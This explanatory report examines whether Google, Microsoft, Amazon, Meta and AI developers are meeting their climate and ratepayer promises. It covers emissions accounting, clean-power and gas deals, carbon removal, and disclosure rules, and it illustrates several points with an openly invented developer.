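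Meta's interim targets were hard to reconcile with net zero even before the review. By the end of 2031, it aims to cut emissions from its own fuel and purchased electricity by 42% from their 2021 level and keep all its other emissions no higher than in 2021. It could meet both targets and still emit millions of tonnes a year after its net-zero date, nearly all of which it would have to balance with carbon removal.

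Amazon's electricity target expired at the end of 2025. The company plans to report the percentage of its energy that is carbon-free, a category that includes nuclear power, but its list of goals sets no target percentage. Google and Microsoft have kept their target dates. Google has acknowledged that reaching its climate "moonshot" is "getting harder", according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. When Scripps News asked Microsoft about its 2030 goal, the company pointed to the foreword of its latest report, in which it denies lowering its ambition.

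### Scopes and accounting methods

Companies divide their emissions into three scopes. Scope 1 is what a company emits directly, for example from backup generators and delivery vans. Scope 2 comes from generating the electricity it buys. Scope 3 covers the rest of the value chain, including the manufacture of servers, steel and cement. Building a data centre therefore adds mostly to Scope 3, and running it adds mostly to Scope 2.

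A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from the average emissions intensity of the grid where it uses electricity (the location-based method) or from the contracts and certificates it has bought (the market-based method). A renewable energy certificate represents one megawatt-hour of renewable generation, and its owner can sell it separately from the electricity.

Suppose a data centre uses 1 terawatt-hour (TWh), or a billion kilowatt-hours, of electricity in a year, and its grid emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

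| Method | Calculation | Emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Location-based | 1 billion kWh × 0.4 kg | 400,000 tonnes |
| Market-based, with certificates for 1 TWh | 0 kWh left uncovered | 0 tonnes |
| Hourly matching, with 65% of use matched | 0.35 billion kWh × 0.4 kg | 140,000 tonnes |

The certificates may come from solar farms that generate nothing at night, or from another grid. Hourly matching counts only carbon-free supply on the same grid in the same hour, so it identifies unmatched night-time use that an annual total obscures. The 140,000-tonne figure is based on the grid's emissions per kilowatt-hour being the same at all hours. If the grid burns more coal and gas at night and emits 0.5 kg per kilowatt-hour during the unmatched hours, the figure is 175,000 tonnes.

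Hourly matching doesn't count the emissions that surplus clean power prevents elsewhere. If a company's solar farm generates more at noon than its data centre needs, the rest may replace gas power for somebody else. A solar farm on a distant grid that runs on coal may even prevent more emissions than one next to the data centre. These benefits are real, but a company can report them separately. Subtracting them from its own emissions makes it harder to tell what its data centres run on.

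Certificates also differ in whether they lead to new energy projects. An old wind farm will usually keep running whether or not a technology company buys its certificates. Punto Informatico's *Meta, emissioni di CO2 in aumento o in calo?* cites 2022 research that found many companies overestimate the emissions they avoid through certificates, because the certificates are often too cheap to support new projects. The article adds that separate certificates of this kind are only a small part of Meta's purchases, and that the company mostly supports new wind and solar projects.

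Even so, the choice of method nearly halves Meta's total. Clubic's *Meta réévalue son objectif zéro émission nette pour 2030* puts the company's 2025 emissions at 21.7 million tonnes before counting its electricity contracts and 11.8 million after. Miljö & Utveckling's *Hållbarhetsredovisning* puts its electricity use at nearly 25 TWh. The difference of 9.9 million tonnes is therefore about 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour, the same as the grid in the example, so the contracts probably remove nearly all the emissions from Meta's electricity on paper.

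### Where the increase comes from

Total market-based emissions have risen at all four companies since they set their targets. The table below gives Google's emissions as an index, and Meta's row covers only two years.

| Company | Starting total | Latest total | Change over the period | Change in the latest year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 100 (2019) | 181 (2025) | +81% | +18% |
| Microsoft | 13 million tonnes (fiscal 2020) | 20.3 million tonnes (fiscal 2025) | +58% | +25% |
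| Amazon | 51 million tonnes (2019) | 80.9 million tonnes (2025) | +58% | +16% |
| Meta | 7.4 million tonnes (2023) | 11.8 million tonnes (2025) | +59% | +45% |

Amazon's total is the largest partly because the company delivers parcels, so readers can't use the table to rank the companies by their AI emissions. Google's total includes only the emissions it counts towards its climate targets, as ESG Dive notes.

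Google's total emissions rose by 18% in 2025 because of its supply chain. PPC Land's *Google cuts operational emissions 2% as AI supply chain emissions rise 25%* gives figures which, combined with that total, imply that the supply chain made up nearly four-fifths of Google's emissions that year. Trellis' *Google’s AI expansion weighs heavily on climate goals* attributes the growth largely to computing hardware, steel, concrete and other supplies for data centres. The fall in operational emissions is market-based, meaning that it takes Google's clean-energy purchases into account. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity demand rose by 37% in the same year, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level.

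Amazon's figures show a similar pattern. Its supply-chain emissions rose by 20% in 2025 and made up 76% of its total. That rise works out to about 10 million tonnes, or roughly nine-tenths of the company's whole increase. Emissions from purchased electricity rose by 34%, but from a much smaller base, so they added only about 1 million tonnes. Amazon's supply chain also includes outside delivery firms and the manufacture of its own-brand goods, so AI is responsible for only part of the 10 million tonnes.

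According to Clubic, Meta's suppliers emitted 8.7 million tonnes in making servers and other data-centre equipment. That is 74% of Meta's total emissions under market-based accounting, but 40% under location-based accounting. The accounting method also affects how much of the increase in emissions seems to come from running data centres. Meta's location-based total rose by 6.1 million tonnes in 2025, and its market-based total by 3.6 million. The difference of 2.5 million tonnes, about two-fifths of the location-based increase, came from electricity that Meta's contracts cover. So the common claim that AI's emissions come mainly from construction and hardware is partly a result of market-based accounting.

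Microsoft is different because it paused its purchases of certificates from existing renewable projects. Microsoft's *2026 Environmental Sustainability Report* (2026) attributes the 25% rise in its emissions mainly to that pause and to new data centres. Scope 2 rose from nearly 2% of its emissions to 13%. The Next Web's *Microsoft promised to be carbon negative. Its emissions just jumped 25%* puts total emissions at 16.2 million tonnes in the first year and 20.3 million in the second. Scope 2 therefore grew by about 2.3 million tonnes, more than half of the total increase of 4.1 million. Without that growth, Microsoft's emissions would have risen by about 11%.

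Microsoft is now putting money into longer-term contracts for new renewable power, according to OPB's *Microsoft’s climate-warming emissions surge 25%, driven by AI* (2026). This is probably better for the climate than the certificates it used to buy, but it makes the company's record look worse. A competitor that kept buying cheap certificates would report lower emissions from the same electricity. The change also means that Microsoft's earlier figures, which put Scope 2 at 2% or 3% of the total, made its record look better than it was.

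Microsoft still matched 100% of its annual electricity use with renewable energy in fiscal 2025. Amazon makes the same claim for 2025, although purchased electricity accounted for about 4 million tonnes of its emissions. This is probably because companies add up electricity use and renewable generation worldwide for their matching claims, while the Scope 2 rules accept only certificates from the market where a company uses the power. Surplus wind power in Texas can then offset a data centre's electricity use in Singapore in the matching claim, but not in the Scope 2 figure.

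Emissions from building and equipping data centres closely follow capital expenditure. A company's accounts spread the cost of a server over several years, but its emissions report for the year of purchase includes all the emissions from making it. An investment boom therefore raises reported emissions immediately, and they would fall just as quickly if the company stopped buying. Emissions from electricity start later and continue for as long as the data centre runs.

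PRI's *Report or address data center climate goals at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* presents a shareholder proposal about how Meta will meet its climate commitments, given that it reportedly plans to spend $600 billion on AI by 2028. According to the proposal, emissions from the energy used by Meta's data centres have risen by 223% since 2019. Several gas projects for these data centres are under way, and Scripps News reports that the 2025 figures do not yet reflect their full impact.

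### Falling intensity and rising totals

The companies' main defence is that their emissions have grown more slowly than their business. Amazon's emissions per dollar of revenue, which it calls carbon intensity, were 38% lower in 2025 than in 2019. The company presents this as evidence that its strategy is working. Intensity and total emissions are connected by a simple formula:

total emissions = revenue × emissions per dollar of revenue

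Amazon's revenue rose to 2.56 times its 2019 level, while its emissions per dollar of revenue fell to 0.62 times their 2019 level. Together these figures imply that total emissions rose by 59%, which matches the reported 58% apart from rounding. Amazon therefore did reduce its emissions per dollar, but its revenue grew enough that total emissions still rose.

Over those six years Amazon's revenue grew by about 17% a year. Its emissions per dollar of revenue needed to fall by 14.5% a year to keep total emissions level, but fell by about 8% a year. In 2025 this intensity rose by 3%, which GeekWire's *The cost of the AI boom* describes as the first increase since 2019. Meta's intensity rose by nearly 19% in the same year, according to Miljö & Utveckling, so Meta can't cite falling intensity in its defence for 2025.

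Microsoft made a similar argument in its previous report. Windows Central's *Microsoft admits that its carbon emissions have soared* quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who called a 23.4% rise in emissions since 2020 modest because energy use had grown by 168% and revenue by 71%. A year later, emissions were 58% above their 2020 level.

Electricity use can still rise as chips become more efficient if demand grows faster. Amazon reports that its Trainium3 chip generates more than five times as much output per megawatt as its predecessor. With a fivefold gain, producing ten times as much output would still take twice as much electricity. Efficiency may also increase demand by making each answer cheaper.

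Google and Microsoft also compare their emissions with what they might have been. Google estimates its 2025 footprint "would have been five times larger" without its efforts, according to ESG Dive. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) counts more than 58 million tonnes of avoided emissions, including savings from actions it took as part of normal operations. Google would buy efficient chips even without a climate target, since they save money. It would presumably also have built far fewer data centres if each had needed several times as much power. The estimate is decent evidence that efficiency matters, but it does little to show how much the climate target contributed.

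Microsoft makes a narrower comparison, estimating that its emissions would have reached 34 million tonnes in fiscal 2025 without carbon-free electricity, sustainable fuels, and emissions cuts from its Xbox consoles and Surface computers. Some of these measures cost money that Microsoft might not otherwise have spent. But the emissions savings from electricity purchases depend on how the company counts its contracts, so the estimate has the same problems as market-based accounting.

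The companies argue more convincingly that cutting emissions takes time. When Amazon announced its net-zero target in 2019, it expected that growth might raise emissions before they fell. Clean power also takes years to come online. Meta has contracted more than 30 gigawatts, of which about 12 produce electricity, and Microsoft has agreements for up to 40 gigawatts, of which 19 are online. Meta's executives blame long waits for grid connections, slow permits and a lack of transmission lines. As more of these projects start up, emissions per unit of electricity used should fall.

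New data centres will still add to demand while the companies wait for the power plants, and DW quotes Google's sustainability chief, Kate Brandt, as saying that AI construction is "accelerating faster than the grid is decarbonizing". Clean-power contracts for data centres also don't reduce emissions from the factories that make the servers. Meta wants two-thirds of its suppliers to set emissions targets by the end of 2026, and suppliers responsible for 62% of its emissions have done so, according to UA.News' *Meta revises timeline for net-zero emissions by 2030*. Because suppliers only have to set a target, Meta could well meet this goal soon after a year in which its supply-chain emissions soared. Bromley and Powell described this kind of gap between means and ends.

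Outside assessments are mostly critical. S&P Global (2026), a financial information company, notes that critics have long called the certificates Microsoft stopped buying a form of greenwashing. In 2025 researchers told Computer Weekly that investment in generative AI was a major reason for Google's "climate failings". By their count, only Google's Scope 1 emissions had fallen since 2019, and these made up about 0.3% of the total. Google disputes their criticism of its reporting. The Climate Group is more specific about Meta's departure, saying that Meta no longer met RE100's technical criteria because of the new gas power.

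The 2030 targets now look very hard to reach. To return to its 2019 emissions level by 2030, Google would have to cut emissions by about 11% a year from 2025. Microsoft would have to cut its emissions by about 9% a year to return to its fiscal 2020 level. Both would still have to eliminate or remove the emissions that remained at those levels. Amazon has until 2040, so cuts of 3% a year would return it to its 2019 level, but it would still be emitting about 51 million tonnes a year.

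### Water

The companies are doing much better on water. Microsoft replenished more water than it withdrew for the first time in fiscal 2025, five years before its deadline. Amazon was 75% of the way to its data-centre goal in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. Google replenished 78% of the fresh water it consumed, although Axios reports that its total water consumption rose by 34%, to 10.9 billion gallons.

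A company can meet a water target without using less water if it pays for projects such as wetland restoration, which may be in a different place from its data centres. Meta restored 11 billion litres in 2025, nearly four times what its sites consumed, but its consumption in regions short of water rose from 750 million litres to 931 million. Microsoft concedes that replenishing global volumes "is not enough" and plans to return more water to the river basins where it operates.

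Water targets also usually leave out the water that power stations use. Clubic reports that Meta's renewable-energy suppliers consumed 13.2 billion litres in 2025, more than Meta restored. Amazon's goal covers only the water its data centres use directly. To be comparable with the net-zero targets, which include suppliers' emissions, water targets would have to include suppliers' water.

### Who reports the emissions of rented computing?

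OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. The owner of a data centre normally reports emissions from its electricity under Scope 2 and emissions from making its servers under Scope 3. For a customer that rents the servers, both fall under Scope 3, so adding the two companies' totals can count the same tonne twice. If a developer leases a whole building and operates the equipment itself, the electricity emissions may fall under the developer's Scope 2 instead. Those from Anthropic's use of an entire SpaceXAI data centre in Memphis could fall under Anthropic's Scope 2 or Scope 3, depending on who controls the equipment.

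Amazon names Anthropic and OpenAI as customers for its AI computing. Its emissions total of 80.9 million tonnes also covers its other cloud customers, warehouses and delivery vans, so readers cannot tell how much comes from either developer's computing. However, Amazon gives its cloud customers a tool that estimates their emissions in all three scopes, by region and service, using a method that a third party has verified. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore find out roughly what their computing on Amazon's servers emits, and could publish it.

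Where a developer has disclosed its capacity, its electricity emissions can be roughly estimated. OpenAI reported about 1.9 gigawatts for 2025. At an average load of 80%, which is an assumption, that would use about 13.3 TWh in a full year. On a grid that emits 0.4 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the location-based figure would be about 5.3 million tonnes, more than half the comparable figure for Meta's electricity. The market-based figure could be close to zero if OpenAI's suppliers had bought enough clean-energy certificates. Neither figure includes emissions from manufacturing the chips.

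When AI developers rent computing, their decisions can also make it harder for the provider to meet its climate target. Microsoft has promised to become carbon negative, but its customers help decide how much computing it must build. A developer that orders another gigawatt adds to Microsoft's emissions without breaking any promise of its own. Anthropic's promise to pay for grid upgrades does not limit these emissions. It covers the cost of connecting data centres, and Anthropic could keep it whether the electricity came from wind or coal.

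To close the gap, a developer would need to publish its electricity use by region, its location-based emissions, the share of its electricity that suppliers match hour by hour, and its portion of the emissions from making the servers. Regional figures matter because generating a gigawatt-hour on a coal-heavy grid can emit many times as much as on a mostly hydroelectric or nuclear one. Most of this information would have to come from the cloud companies, and a developer with a contract worth billions of dollars is in a good position to ask for it.

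## What kinds of energy and carbon removal are developers paying for?

AI developers and their cloud suppliers buy energy in several ways, and some of these purchases add no clean electricity to the grid. A few companies also pay others to remove carbon dioxide from the air. How much this spending helps a company meet its climate promises depends on what the money buys.

### What each purchase adds

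| Purchase | What the company gets | Does it add clean supply? |
|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy certificate | The right to claim one megawatt-hour of renewable generation | Rarely, if the wind or solar farm already exists |
| Power purchase agreement for a new plant | Electricity at a fixed price, often for 10 to 20 years | Usually, if the builder needed the contract to get a loan |
| Contract with an existing nuclear plant | Steady carbon-free electricity | Only if it prevents a closure or pays for a restart or expansion |
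| Ownership of a power plant | The plant and everything it generates | Only if the plant is new and carbon-free |
| On-site gas generators | Electricity without a long wait for a grid connection | No |
| Carbon removal credit | One tonne of carbon dioxide taken from the air and stored | No, but it can balance a tonne that the company emits |

A power purchase agreement (PPA) helps a new plant get built because the builder can borrow against the promised income. Many PPAs are purely financial. The plant sells its electricity on the local market, and the two sides settle the difference between the market price and the agreed price.

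Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, signs a PPA of this kind with a new solar farm that generates 1 TWh a year. The agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour for 15 years, which gives the contract a headline value of $750 million. If the market price averages $40, Larkfield pays the solar farm the $10 difference on each megawatt-hour, or $150 million over the 15 years. If the market price averages $60, the solar farm pays Larkfield $150 million. The climate benefit is the same in both cases. The headline value of a PPA therefore overstates the buyer's net cost, and the net cost is a poor measure of how much clean power the contract added.

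A contract with an existing reactor is harder to count as new clean supply. If Larkfield buys all the output of a 1,000-megawatt reactor that has run for decades, the grid's other customers have to replace that supply, often with gas. If Larkfield also pays for an upgrade that raises the reactor's output by 50 megawatts, it adds 50 megawatts of clean supply, though it could advertise a contract for 1,050. It could fairly claim the full amount if the owner would otherwise have shut the reactor down, but outsiders can seldom be sure of that.

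### Solar, wind and nuclear contracts

Big technology companies have signed many clean-power contracts. Biz New Orleans' *CEBA Points to Tech Investment Behind Ratepayer Pledge* reports figures from the Clean Energy Buyers Association, whose members include many of these companies. Corporate buyers in the United States have contracted for more than 127 gigawatts since 2014, and at least 65.6 gigawatts, about half, is operating. The total includes solar, wind, nuclear and geothermal power, as well as batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

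Amazon has more than 700 energy projects with a combined capacity of over 40 gigawatts, about as much as Microsoft's agreements. By early 2026 Meta had supported nearly 28 gigawatts of new clean generation, and Google had added more than 22 gigawatts to grids around the world over the previous decade. These totals can't be compared with capital expenditure because the companies don't publish the contract prices needed to convert gigawatts into money.

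A gigawatt of nuclear capacity generates nearly 8 TWh a year, while a gigawatt of solar panels generates roughly 2 TWh because the sun is often low or absent. Meta's plan to procure 6.6 gigawatts of nuclear power by 2035 may therefore matter more than a much larger amount of solar. At 90% of full output, that nuclear capacity would supply about 52 TWh a year, twice the electricity Meta used in 2025. How much of that is new clean supply depends on how many of the reactors are already running.

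Amazon is also developing small modular reactors, which factories would build in parts and ship to the site. Their capacity could reach 960 megawatts, or about 2% of the company's 40 gigawatts.

### Microsoft's carbon removal

Microsoft's purchases of carbon removal support its climate promise more directly than most energy contracts do. The company will still have emissions in 2030, so it can become carbon negative by then only by paying for removals. According to Exame's *Microsoft teria encerrado maior programa de créditos de carbono no mundo* (2026), Microsoft said in January that it had contracts with more than 60 projects for over 78 million tonnes, and the research firm BloombergNEF estimated that it made 96% of all carbon removal purchases in 2025.

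S&P Global, citing the data provider CDR.fyi, gives a lower figure for Microsoft of 36.4 million tonnes, compared with 1.8 million for the next-largest buyer, a coalition of companies called Frontier. Microsoft's total is probably lower in this data because CDR.fyi concentrates on durable removal, which stores carbon for centuries, while Microsoft also buys credits from forests and other natural projects.

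In April 2026, Microsoft employees began telling project developers that the company was suspending carbon removal purchases. Exame reports that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg at least one employee gave financial reasons. Four other developers with Microsoft contracts had heard nothing official. Melanie Nakagawa, Microsoft's chief sustainability officer, replied that "our carbon removal program has not ended", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Rejects Speculation It’s Axing Its Carbon Business* (2026).

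She was right that it hadn't ended. In June, Microsoft agreed to buy nearly 37,000 tonnes of carbon removal from Alt Carbon, an Indian company that spreads crushed rock to absorb carbon dioxide (Servan, 2026, *Un accord symbolique pour Microsoft dans la course au climat*). That is only about 0.2% of Microsoft's yearly emissions. By mid-July, Microsoft had bought 8.55 million tonnes of credits in 2026, about 80% less than in the same period of 2025, according to BloombergNEF figures in ESG Post's *Microsoft reduces carbon removal credit purchases by 80%*.

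The fall looks steep partly because purchases in 2025 were unusually high. An 80% drop to 8.55 million tonnes implies that Microsoft bought about 43 million in the first half of 2025, more than half of all it had contracted by January 2026. The Carbon Business Council, an industry group, told S&P Global that a pause would be a sign of a maturing market, though its members have a reason to reassure investors.

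A more serious problem is that Microsoft would need more than 20 million tonnes of removals in a single year to be carbon negative at its latest emissions level. Assuming projects deliver the 78 million tonnes evenly over 15 years, Microsoft would get about 5 million a year. Deliveries have also been slow. Figures in *Durable CDR Market Update* (Rink, 2026) imply that Microsoft and Frontier together held 83% of the contracted tonnes of durable removal but had received only 10% of the delivered tonnes.

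Microsoft has committed far less to carbon removal than it spends on AI. DT Next's *Nascent market* puts all carbon-removal purchases to date at $11.9 billion and Microsoft's share at 79%. If that is a share of the money rather than the tonnes, Microsoft has committed about $9.4 billion since it entered the market in 2020. *Microsoft investit davantage dans une IA polluante* (Loupia, 2026) reports that the company spent $41 billion on AI infrastructure between April and June 2026 alone, so its removal commitments would equal about 23% of that quarter's spending. Much of the $9.4 billion may also be unpaid, because buyers of carbon removal typically pay on delivery.

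ESG Post reports that Microsoft cut its purchases as it redirected money to AI infrastructure. Microsoft is spending $41 billion a quarter, so it could probably have afforded both. If the cut lasts, it would reflect Microsoft's priorities more than a lack of money.

### Promises to protect household bills

Data centres can raise other people's electricity bills, and in 2026 most large AI companies promised to prevent this. In January, seven companies, including Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, replied to an inquiry by three Democratic senators. *Big tech is increasingly promising to pay for spiking power costs* (Nilsen, 2026) reports that Google promised to pay for all the electricity its data centres use, and that Meta said it already paid the full cost of electricity for its own.

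A data centre that pays for its own electricity can still raise other customers' bills. Suppose existing customers buy 100 units of electricity at $10 each, for $1,000. A data centre needs another 5 units, and the extra demand pushes the price up to $13. The data centre pays $65 for its own supply, and the existing customers' bill rises to $1,300. The data centre would have to pay another $300, nearly five times its own bill, to leave them no worse off.

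In February, Anthropic promised in *Covering electricity price increases* to pay for grid upgrades and bring new generation online to match its data centres' needs. Where that generation isn't ready, it will work with utilities and outside experts to estimate how much its demand raises prices, and cover the difference. The promise is fairly specific, although Anthropic hasn't said which estimate would be binding.

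On 4 March, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI (now SpaceXAI) signed the White House's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They agreed to "build, bring, or buy" the new power they need, and to pay for that power and the grid upgrades their data centres require, whether or not they use them. The other two parts of the pledge cover local jobs and sharing backup generators in emergencies.

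The promise to pay regardless of use could be expensive. If a utility built a plant and power lines for Larkfield that cost $100 million a year for 15 years, and Larkfield closed its data centre after three years, $1.2 billion would still be owed. Under the pledge, Larkfield should pay that amount, which the utility might otherwise pass on to other customers. But Mondaq's *White House's "BYOG" Policy Creates Opportunities*, a legal analysis, points out that the pledge is voluntary and doesn't specify its duration, so Larkfield could argue that it had promised less than 15 years.

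Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* found no provision in the pledge for independent audits or penalties, and no method for deciding whether a company has paid enough. According to the EPA (2026), the US environmental regulator, a presidential proclamation went further, declaring that the signatories guarantee no increase in household electricity costs. This is a commitment to an outcome, and judging it would require estimating what bills would have been without the data centres.

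Such an estimate exists for PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM pays power plants to be available at peak times, at a price set by auction. When it forecasts higher demand, it has to buy more capacity. *Data Centers Added $29 Billion to Power Bills in 13 States* (Hammer) gives the auction results and the independent market monitor's estimates of the data centres' contribution.

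| Delivery year | Auction price per megawatt-day | Cost attributed to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | Not in the estimate |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.33 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.27 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion |

The $29.4 billion total is an estimate of the difference between what the auctions cost and what they would have cost without the forecast demand from data centres. Prices were also affected by the loss of more than 9 gigawatts of older power plants in PJM between 2023 and 2025, and by changes to PJM's rules on how much wind and solar count. A price cap held down prices in the last three auctions, so the falling cost in the last column doesn't mean the problem is easing. Without the cap, the 2028/29 price would have been $554.72.

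Most of the money isn't due yet either. PJM's delivery years begin in June, so by the end of November 2026 customers had been charged for one full year and half of another, or about $13 billion of the $29.4 billion. If data centres had to cover the whole sum, they would pay less than Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in one quarter, so large technology companies could afford to keep a strict version of the promise.

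Critics have also exaggerated the effect on households. Senator Elizabeth Warren claimed that bills near large data centres had risen by as much as 267% in five years. *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough, 2026) rated this mostly false because the figure is for wholesale prices, which make up only part of a bill. It also found that utilities had passed some of the cost of data centres on to consumers.

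There is much less evidence of what the signatories have paid. In July, the White House expanded the pledge to 23 governors, more than 150 electricity sellers and 29 data-centre developers, and gave two examples of progress, according to MeriTalk's *White House Expands Pledge to Protect Consumers From AI Data Center Growth*. In Georgia, the utility Southern Company is freezing its base rates until the end of 2029, which should save a typical household more than $100 a year. In Louisiana, Meta is paying the full cost of connecting its Richland Parish data centre to the grid.

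The Georgia example is a utility's decision on rates and doesn't show how much any AI company contributed. In the Louisiana example, a signatory paid for connection costs, but these are only one way a data centre can raise bills. The White House also said that the pledge now covers 80% of the power delivered to American homes and businesses. That figure is the participating utilities' share of the electricity delivered, and it doesn't depend on how much the technology companies have paid.

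Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard Law School's electricity law initiative, told Nilsen that utilities and data centres often sign secret contracts, which makes it very hard to find out what a company pays. A public register of what is paid for each data centre would solve most of this problem if it listed electricity, grid upgrades and compensation for higher prices separately.

A stricter test may come from PJM. In August it asked federal regulators to approve a plan under which new data centres that don't bring their own capacity could lose power during heatwaves and cold snaps from June 2027. PJM would compensate data centres for these cuts (Chilsen, 2026, *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*). It noted in its filing that companies could waive the compensation, and that the pledge obliges signatories to do so. If regulators approve the plan, outsiders will be able to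 see which signatories accept the compensation.

Congress has been less demanding. The House voted 417–3 for a Ratepayer Protection Act that would require state regulators to consider making large users pay the full extra cost of new grid upgrades, but would let them reject the rule, according to The Blaze's *The dirty secret behind Big Tech’s data center boom* (2026).

### Gas for particular data centres

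The White House pledge requires power from new or additional plants but, according to Mondaq, does not specify what kind. A company can therefore keep its promise on electricity bills by burning gas, even if that makes its climate target harder to reach.

Many developers seem to be planning to supply their own electricity. Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects, found 46 planned US data centres that would do this (cited in Buntz, 2026, *White House wins pledge from tech firms*). Together they would need about 56 gigawatts, or 30% of all planned data-centre capacity. In *How AI is powered* (2026), the campaign group Better Data Center Project counts 177 gigawatts of gas plants planned for data centres, and estimates that less than 20% of the energy from self-supply projects will be renewable by 2032. The planned gas capacity exceeds the 127 gigawatts of clean power that corporate buyers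 have contracted for since 2014. But half of that clean capacity is already operating, and developers will probably cancel some of the gas plants.

Meta is building a data centre in Ohio with on-site gas generation from the pipeline company Williams, in a deal that Buntz reports is worth $1.6 billion. That is about 0.3% of the $600 billion Meta reportedly plans to spend on AI by 2028. Power equipment is cheap compared with chips, so a gas plant can take up a small share of the budget and still emit carbon dioxide for decades.

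Hong (2026) reports in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers* that Anthropic is paying $3.4 billion for 1.7 gigawatts of gas generators, which should become available within two years. The Financial Times identified Anthropic as the buyer and called the deal the largest direct investment in generating equipment by an AI company. The seller's adviser had described the buyer only as a "frontier AI lab", and Anthropic did not respond to Hong's request for comment.

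The price works out at $2 million per megawatt. The total is about 0.4% of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic had committed to computing and infrastructure by November, or 5% of the $70.7 billion due within a year. The 5% figure is a little too high, because the generators will arrive over two years. If they run at 80% of capacity and emit 0.45 kg of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, a typical figure for gas engines, they will emit about 5.4 million tonnes a year, nearly half of Meta's total market-based emissions for 2025. Better Data Center Project estimates that all of Anthropic's planned computing could emit 32 million tonnes in 2028, though that depends on partners finishing a great deal of construction on time.

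The generators help Anthropic keep its February promise because they add new generation and need less from the grid. Anthropic will also bear the fuel costs at some of its planned gas-powered sites, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026). But the company told investors that it expects more competition for gas and pipeline capacity as data centres turn to gas. Households that heat with gas, or get their electricity from gas plants, would face the same competition. Anthropic's promise covers the effect of its data centres on electricity prices, but it's unclear whether that includes increases caused by higher gas prices.

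### The turbines in Southaven

A company that supplies its own power can still burden its neighbours, as SpaceXAI's gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, show. The turbines power Colossus 2, a data centre about a mile away across the state line in Memphis. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued the company on 14 April 2026 for building and running a power plant without air permits, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. At the time, the NAACP counted at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of 495 megawatts. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

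In its original complaint, the NAACP estimated that the plant could emit about 1,700 US tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of cancer-causing formaldehyde a year. The group now estimates more than 5,000 and 47 tons, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The larger number of turbines could account for most of the increase. The court has not ruled on the plaintiffs' estimates.

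SpaceXAI argued that it needed no permits because the turbines sit on trailers and are therefore mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator had accepted this in July 2025 on the understanding that the turbines were temporary. The regulator allows them to run for up to 12 months, and it recently gave some another five months because the permanent turbines, which have permits, were late. The federal EPA took the opposite view of the exemption in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

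Using trailers lets the company avoid the wait for some large gas turbines, which now exceeds five years and would leave a developer far behind its rivals. The Justice Department tried to end the case on national security grounds because the US military uses SpaceXAI's models, but Judge Debra Brown rejected that attempt on 19 October. On 30 October she also refused the company's request to dismiss the case. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air-quality plan, rejecting the company's main argument for running them without permits. She has not yet decided whether SpaceXAI broke the law or whether it must switch the turbines off in the meantime.

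Something similar happened at the company's first Memphis data centre. The company ran as many as 35 turbines there, without permits according to the NAACP, then removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15. Even if it complied in the end, its neighbours could object that they had breathed the exhaust while the company benefited from the electricity.

SpaceXAI has announced a $20 billion investment in Southaven but has not published a separate price for the turbines, so their share of its spending is unknown. In August it said it would replace the unpermitted turbines with a larger, permitted plant, which could take at least a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*. Permits would limit the pollutants that harm people nearby, but if the new plant also runs on gas and generates more electricity, it could emit more carbon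 than the turbines it replaces.

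## What must companies disclose about the spending behind their promises?

Regulators have written much more detailed disclosure rules for climate than for AI safety. Some climate rules require a company to report the funding for a target, while AI safety laws mostly require a developer to publish its plan for managing risk. The difference is smaller in practice because the climate rules that cover spending mostly don't apply to the American parent companies that build the largest models.

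### International and European climate standards

The main international standard is *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures* (2023), issued by the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB). The ISSB is part of the foundation that also oversees the accounting rules used in most countries outside the United States. IFRS S2 requires a company with a climate target to explain how it plans to reach the target, how it is resourcing the plan, and what progress it has made on plans it disclosed earlier. The company must also report how much capital expenditure, financing or investment it has "deployed towards climate-related risks and opportunities", in the wording of CGMA's guide for management accountants, *What are the requirements for disclosure of climate-related financial information?*

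If Larkfield, the invented developer, spent $1 billion on a solar farm to meet a net-zero target, it would have to include that amount in its disclosure. But the standard doesn't list which investments count, and the company doesn't have to express the amount as a share of its total investment. ISSB's *IFRS S2 Climate-related Disclosures Illustrative Guidance* suggests percentages a company could use, such as the share of revenue it invests in research on lower-carbon products.

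IFRS S2 requires companies to report how climate risks and opportunities affect their finances, but they can omit a number if they can't separate the effect from others or if the estimate would be too uncertain to be useful. For example, a company may well be unable to separate out the climate-related effect of a cooling system that saves both money and electricity. For future effects, a company can also omit the number if it lacks the skills or resources to produce one. A company that omits a number must explain why and name the lines in its accounts likely to be affected.

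IFRS S2 binds a company only where a government or stock exchange has adopted it, and the United States has not. Hong Kong's exchange has based its climate rules on the standard, so MiniMax and Z.ai, which are listed there, face more detailed disclosure rules on climate investment than OpenAI does, although both are far smaller.

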